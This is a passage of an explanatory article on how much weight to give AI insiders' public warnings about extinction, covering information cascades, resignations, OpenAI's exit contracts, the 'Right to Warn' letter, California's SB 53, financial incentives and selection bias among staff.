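Lichtenberg also mentions a related idea, the information cascade, in which people copy others because they assume that the others know something. Suppose people are initially undecided about a warning, and each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. The first two both find the warning convincing and share it. A third person has the opposite hunch, but two hunches outweigh one, so it is sensible for them to share it too. Everyone after that is in the same position. A million people may end up sharing the warning,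 but their sharing provides no more evidence for it than the first two hunches did.

If people's hunches are right 70% of the time, a true warning would get this start 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and a false one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The crowd would then be some evidence, but no more than two people could have provided. The average user of X probably has a hunch about extinction that is no better than a coin toss, in which case true and false warnings would spread equally often and the number of views would be no evidence.

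A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so going from 150 views to 150 million made Coxon's claim neither more nor less credible. Hubinger's reply is different, because he had worked on the problem for years and answered before the thread became a worldwide story.

### How many people these voices speak for

The evidence of what some insiders believe is strong. Their accounts largely agree, even though Coxon worked on building models, Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked on making them safe, and Turner worked at a different company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI seemed increasingly spooked over months of conversations, though it adds that outsiders can't validate or appraise the warnings. The September posts contain very little that wasn't already public about whether these fears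 are justified.

It's much less clear how many of their colleagues agree. The best-known statements of support came from five current Anthropic employees, Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Wang and Drake Thomas. They are about one in 1,100 of the more than 5,500 people who list the company as their employer. The July letter is a far larger sample, but its signatories endorsed a plan for pacing AI, not a belief about extinction. Neither the statements nor the letter can show whether most staff expect a catastrophe.

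Statements about what "we" or "my peers" believe also depend on who the speaker's peers are. Suppose a company has 300 safety researchers, 80% of whom fear extinction, and 4,700 other employees, 20% of whom do. A safety researcher would honestly report that nearly everyone at work is afraid, although the company-wide figure is about 24%. Coxon's account is useful here because he came from pre-training, where assessing risk is nobody's job. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his friends there may not have been typical either.

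His own thread is also evidence against the broadest reading of it. If OpenAI's staff haven't taken in the stakes, then "the people building AI" can't all earnestly believe that it might kill everyone. Anthropic's staff were also about three times as likely to sign the letter in July as OpenAI's, and five times as likely as Google's. The belief seems to be common at Anthropic, which attracts people who already hold it, and less widespread elsewhere. Senior employees may well be the most concerned, as Marks remarked, but thezvi suspects that the letter's organisers concentrated on senior people, so the famous names on it are weak evidence of this.

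An anonymous survey of staff would settle most of this. Grace had to find the addresses of 20,000 AI researchers and offer them $50 each, and most never replied. A frontier company could put her questions to its entire staff in an afternoon and publish the answers.

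## Whether leaving a company makes a warning more credible

An anonymous staff survey would be useful because employees have good reasons to be careful about what they say under their own names. People who quit lose some of those reasons but keep others. They may also gain new reasons to speak up, some of which have little to do with AI.

### What ties people to a company

At the frontier companies, shares can matter more than salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee and totals about 46% of the company's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

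These shares vest in stages, and anyone who quits loses whatever hasn't vested. Companies in the industry usually make new staff wait a year before any shares vest. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. But the change also means that they lose less by quitting in protest after a few months, so outsiders can now infer less from a resignation like that.

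Vested shares can also tie former employees to a company. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. According to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he had about $700,000 in shares that he can't legally sell until the company has gone public and a further waiting period has passed. Ho no longer has a boss at OpenAI, but a large part of his wealth still depends on the company's value.

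Confidentiality obligations also outlast the job. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that he took on no new obligations when he left OpenAI, but that the agreement he signed on joining still limited what he could say. Friendships can also limit what former employees say. Hinton censored himself at Google because it felt wrong to damage his employer, and someone whose friends still work at a company may feel much the same after leaving it.

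Hinton also thinks that people in the industry mostly focus on things other than extinction risk. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as saying that short-term profits drive the owners and curiosity drives the researchers. If he is right, many employees don't talk about extinction because they rarely think about it, and quitting wouldn't change that.

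Someone who leaves and speaks out may get interviews, a book contract, donations for a new organisation or investment in a new company. They also have a reputation to protect, and it's embarrassing to withdraw a prediction that made you famous. But people can resist that pressure. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, according to the NZ Herald, and he later led the work on the scenario "AI 2027". In November 2025 he said that his median date had moved into the 2030s, later than the year in the scenario's title.

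### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main findings. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, risked losing vested shares they had already earned as pay.

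Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Within days, however, Vox obtained documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, Gizmodo reported. He may have signed them without reading them.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released most former employees from their existing agreements. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior staff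 were presumably more likely to have negotiated such terms, so the people who knew most may have been the last to become free to speak.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left in April, before any of this was public. He told the New York Times that his vested shares were worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose them all. TIME puts the amount at about $2 million. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, he kept the shares after OpenAI backed down, so he risked the money without losing it. That hardly matters for judging his sincerity, because he didn't know in April that OpenAI would back down.

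If the contracts meant that a former employee could lose a fortune by criticising OpenAI, earlier praise or silence was weak evidence of approval. Ilya Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Jan Leike attacked its priorities a few days later, both before the company released anyone from the contracts. It's unclear what either of them had signed.

Former employees have since been bolder. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. In their brief, they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Under the old contracts, they might have lost their shares for such criticism.

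### The "Right to Warn" letter and California's law

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wanted companies to

- stop using contracts or the threat of lost shares to prevent criticism about risk,
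- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation,
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets, and
- refrain from punishing people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The list of signatures is good evidence that employees felt unable to speak freely. Four people who then worked at OpenAI signed, all anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Kokotajlo said the OpenAI staff feared retaliation, while a company spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had an anonymous hotline.

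The letter is much weaker evidence about extinction. It mentions that loss of control could end in human extinction, but only in a list of risks that starts with inequality and comes after praise for AI's potential for "unprecedented benefits". It describes no particular incident or hidden danger. The title of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* is a good question. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether the signatories knew alarming things that their contracts forbade them to reveal, or knew little that wasn't already public.

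The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't protect them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal. In 2024 an engineer who thought a company was training a dangerous model too hastily usually couldn't point to a law against it, unlike an engineer reporting a company for dumping poison in a river.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have good reason to believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, they can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also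 provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

That meets much of the letter's demand for anonymous reporting, but very little of its demand for open criticism. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and most of the people who build the models don't hold jobs it covers. Jacob Coxon worked in pre-training and made his case to the public, so either limit would probably have excluded him. The law is better suited to the kind of evidence he didn't offer, such as a document about one dangerous decision.

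### What Coxon and Hinton gave up, and what they kept

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Ten weeks later Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that its market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. On 4 December the shares traded at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price.

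Coxon hasn't said how many shares Anthropic had promised him, so outsiders can't work out his loss. Suppose a researcher had a grant of 20,000 shares that vested evenly over four years. A researcher who left just before the first six months' shares vested would lose 2,500 shares, worth $207,500 at the offer price and about $300,000 on 4 December. The whole grant would be worth about $2.4 million on that date, which is closer to the cost of giving up the job, although most people with those skills could earn a lot elsewhere.

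But Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. His remark about having nothing to gain was only about Anthropic, not his finances in general. The shares will probably lose value if his warning leads to strict limits on AI, but he could profit from his resignation if such warnings advertise the industry. He accused OpenAI and one other company of gambling with people's lives, which would be an unusual way to advertise OpenAI.

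Hinton gave up much less by leaving Google, since he was 75 and wanted to retire. It's unclear whether he kept any Google shares. The University of Toronto's *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development* names him as a backer of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. If he still has a stake in either company, tight regulation could cost him money, so these investments give him no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

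Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, doesn't share Hinton's fears. In a blog post published on the day of one of Hinton's public warnings, Gomez wrote that "stoking existential fear of AI has served as a distraction", according to the Ottawa Business Journal.

### What a sacrifice can show

Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. A warning that AI might kill everyone is harder to fake when the speaker gave up a million dollars to be able to make it, because a person who didn't believe it would usually prefer the money.

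Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a speaker is sincere, so the odds are 7 to 3. The listener then learns that the speaker gave up a lot of money, and thinks a sincere person is four times as likely to do that as an insincere one. The odds become 28 to 3, and the listener should now be about 90% sure (28/31) that the speaker is sincere.

The factor of four is invented, and it should vary by person. Hinton would probably have retired anyway, so his departure might warrant a factor of 1.2, which would raise 70% only to about 74%. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of what he owned, and a factor of ten for him would raise it to about 96%. Leaving OpenAI to found or join Anthropic, as Dario Amodei and Leike did, can't count as much of a financial sacrifice, given what Anthropic's shares are now worth.

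Wanting attention could also be a reason to leave. Mills reports that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and some people would pay for an audience that size. But Coxon had little reason to expect one when he quit, since earlier resignations had attracted far less attention.

A listener can be 90% sure that someone is sincere without being 90% sure that they are right. If experts are twice as likely to worry when the danger is real as when it isn't, one sincere warning should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 18%. An insincere warning should leave it at 10%, because the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real.

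| How sure the listener is that the speaker is sincere | Chance that the danger is real, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 70% | About 16% |
| 90% | About 17% |
| 100% | About 18% |

In this example, the sacrifice raises the listener's confidence in the speaker by 20 percentage points and the estimate of the danger by between one and two points. Even perfect sincerity couldn't take the estimate above 18%. The speaker would need better reasons or new facts to raise it further.

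People have given up far more than company shares for religions that contradict one another. Most of them were surely sincere, but they can't all have been right.

People who leave a company can share what they know more freely than those who stay, but their knowledge goes out of date. In September 2026 Coxon could describe how current models behaved in tests, because he had been working with them a few days earlier. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and Hinton left Google in 2023. Both can still argue about where AI is heading, but the systems they saw inside those companies were much weaker.

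In the case of OpenAI's exit contracts, departures did produce new facts. Former employees described a specific practice and documents confirmed it, so nobody had to trust anyone's motives. The company changed course within about a week. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade can't be checked that way, however much he gave up to make it.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

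When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics have seen such warnings as a way to make AI products "seem all-powerful", and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings when Coxon resigned. Coxon had anticipated this criticism and wrote in his thread that his warning was not "a marketing stunt".

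Gary Marcus argues that talk of extinction has made the companies richer. LeCun, who is even more skeptical of the warnings than Marcus, thinks they are terrible marketing. Coxon says that executives are more afraid in private than they admit in public. All three could be right, since a frightened executive could give a sincere warning that puts off the public but impresses investors.

The suspicion is strongest when a company's leader is raising money. Investors have an obvious reason to like the claim that the company will build superintelligence within a few years, because it suggests how valuable the company might become. The claim that superintelligence may kill people is a different one, though the same executive often makes both in one interview. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders' statements about superintelligence might well contain a lot of marketing hype, but that many researchers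 at the companies believe them, and that he and others outside the companies do too.

People who sell AI disagree about extinction risk. Amodei warns about catastrophe, while Gomez calls the fear a distraction. Mark Zuckerberg complains that his rivals talk too much about doom, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to nearly all of them, objected to Hinton's estimate. All four profit when customers buy more AI, so that shared interest can't explain why they disagree, although each may have found a message that suits his own company.

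Some of the warnings also predate the products. Shane Legg gave his estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, when DeepMind was a young start-up and had no chatbot to promote. Yudkowsky has been worried for even longer, and he wants to halt the work that the companies are selling.

The political effects of these warnings are hard to reconcile with the idea that they are a clever advertising campaign. Huamani quotes Senator Bernie Sanders using the insiders' own words, that the technology "could threaten the future of humanity", to support a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that a week before Coxon's thread, Altman said the industry had done "a terrible job" of telling the public about AI's benefits, which suggests that frightening people was not the plan.

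Marcus could answer that Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the cautious company, then had the largest share offering in history. The warnings didn't scare investors away. But by July OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning more than $100 billion a year between them, so investors had a good reason to want the shares even without any talk of extinction. Showing that the warnings helped would require a comparison with an equally successful company that never mentioned extinction, and there isn't a close enough match.

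Marketing probably explains part of how and when executives talk about the risk. It is a much weaker explanation for warnings from a researcher who leaves before their shares vest, or from a professor with nothing to sell. A warning can also be good for business and still be true. Burglar alarm companies profit from fear of burglary whether burglary is common or rare.

### The sceptics' interests, and Bengio's

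LeCun also left a large AI company, Meta, where he was chief AI scientist until late 2025. He left to start AMI Labs, which builds AI around models of how the world works, much as he had proposed in his 2022 paper. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion from investors in March 2026 and needs them to believe that today's language models have serious limits, which is also one of LeCun's main reasons for dismissing the danger. Strict rules on powerful AI would probably hinder the company as well.

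A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs Anthropic should therefore discount LeCun's reassurances too. But LeCun published his design in 2022 and was dismissing the threat by 2023, long before AMI Labs existed, so his opinions can't have come from the company. He also kept saying the same things after he left Meta, which is some evidence that his salary there wasn't behind them. He has staked his reputation on a rival approach, which suggests that he means what he says about language models, though as with Kokotajlo, that doesn't make him right.

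Ho's case is more complicated. He advised his former colleagues at OpenAI to sell shares when they could, because he thought the price might fall by half but was unlikely to double. That advice could lower the value of his own shares. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement is close, because he thinks models lack "research taste", meaning they are bad at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter.

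His new company, however, sells training data for this sort of judgement-heavy work, and AI companies will pay more for that data if they agree with his diagnosis. Ho therefore has a financial interest on both sides of the question, and it's hard to say which is larger. His argument is easier to examine. Ho says AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, so this autumn's mathematical discoveries don't count against him. He will have been wrong if AI systems begin to choose good experiments in messier sciences.

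Bengio spent his career at a university in Montreal, so he had no frontier company to leave. He made no dramatic sacrifice, but he also had no OpenAI or Google contract to worry about when he changed his mind in 2023. Since 2025 he has led LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and started with about $30 million from donors, who would presumably lose interest if he announced that the danger was small. But he held his opinion before LawZero existed, just as LeCun held his before his company existed.

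| Who | Possible gain if people fear extinction | Possible gain if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Attention | His investment in Cohere |
| Bengio | Donations to LawZero | Nothing obvious |
| Kokotajlo | Donations to his forecasting non-profit | OpenAI shares, if he still has them |
| Coxon | Attention, perhaps a new career | OpenAI shares |
| Evan Hubinger | Support for alignment research | Anthropic shares, presumably |
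| LeCun | Demand for designs with built-in limits | Fewer rules for AMI Labs |
| Marcus | Readers who want a calmer view | A reputation for having been right |
| Huang | Nothing obvious | Sales of Nvidia chips |

Nearly everyone in the table could gain something either way, so excluding every speaker who has an interest would leave hardly anyone. A statement deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's larger interest. Hubinger's estimate is a mild example, since a public that believed him might demand limits that would make his company less valuable. But Anthropic tolerates such statements, so he probably risked less than an employee elsewhere would have.

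### Who leaves and who stays

Resignations give a biased sample of opinion even if every person who resigns is honest. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 100 are very worried about extinction. In one year, 20 of the worried researchers (20%) and 90 of the others (10%) leave. Ten of the worried leavers post a warning, and the other 100 people who left say nothing publicly about the risk. The public hears only from people who are very worried, although 82% of those who left were not.

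A researcher who quit to say that AI almost certainly won't kill anyone would have trouble getting an interview. One leaver, Ho, did attract some attention with a sceptical message. His posts drew hundreds of thousands of views, but mainly because he was talking about share prices, and Coxon's audience was hundreds of times larger.

The same process changes the mix of views among the people who remain. If the company in the example hired nobody and lost staff at those rates for five years, the share of very worried researchers would fall from 10% to about 6%. The staff would look calmer even if nobody had changed their mind, so an outsider would be wrong to take this as good news about safety.

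Hiring has a similar effect. A person who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job building it, and might not get one. Someone who dismisses that danger can take the job without hesitation, as can someone who believes that careful people should do the work before careless ones do. Companies therefore employ few people who share Yudkowsky's view, and staff who say the risk is worth taking are partly explaining why they accepted the job.

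Something like this happened on OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months, leaving about 16 of about 30. He described people giving up one by one rather than a coordinated protest. A poll of the remaining 16 might well have found less alarm than a poll of the original 30, even if no one had learned anything reassuring.
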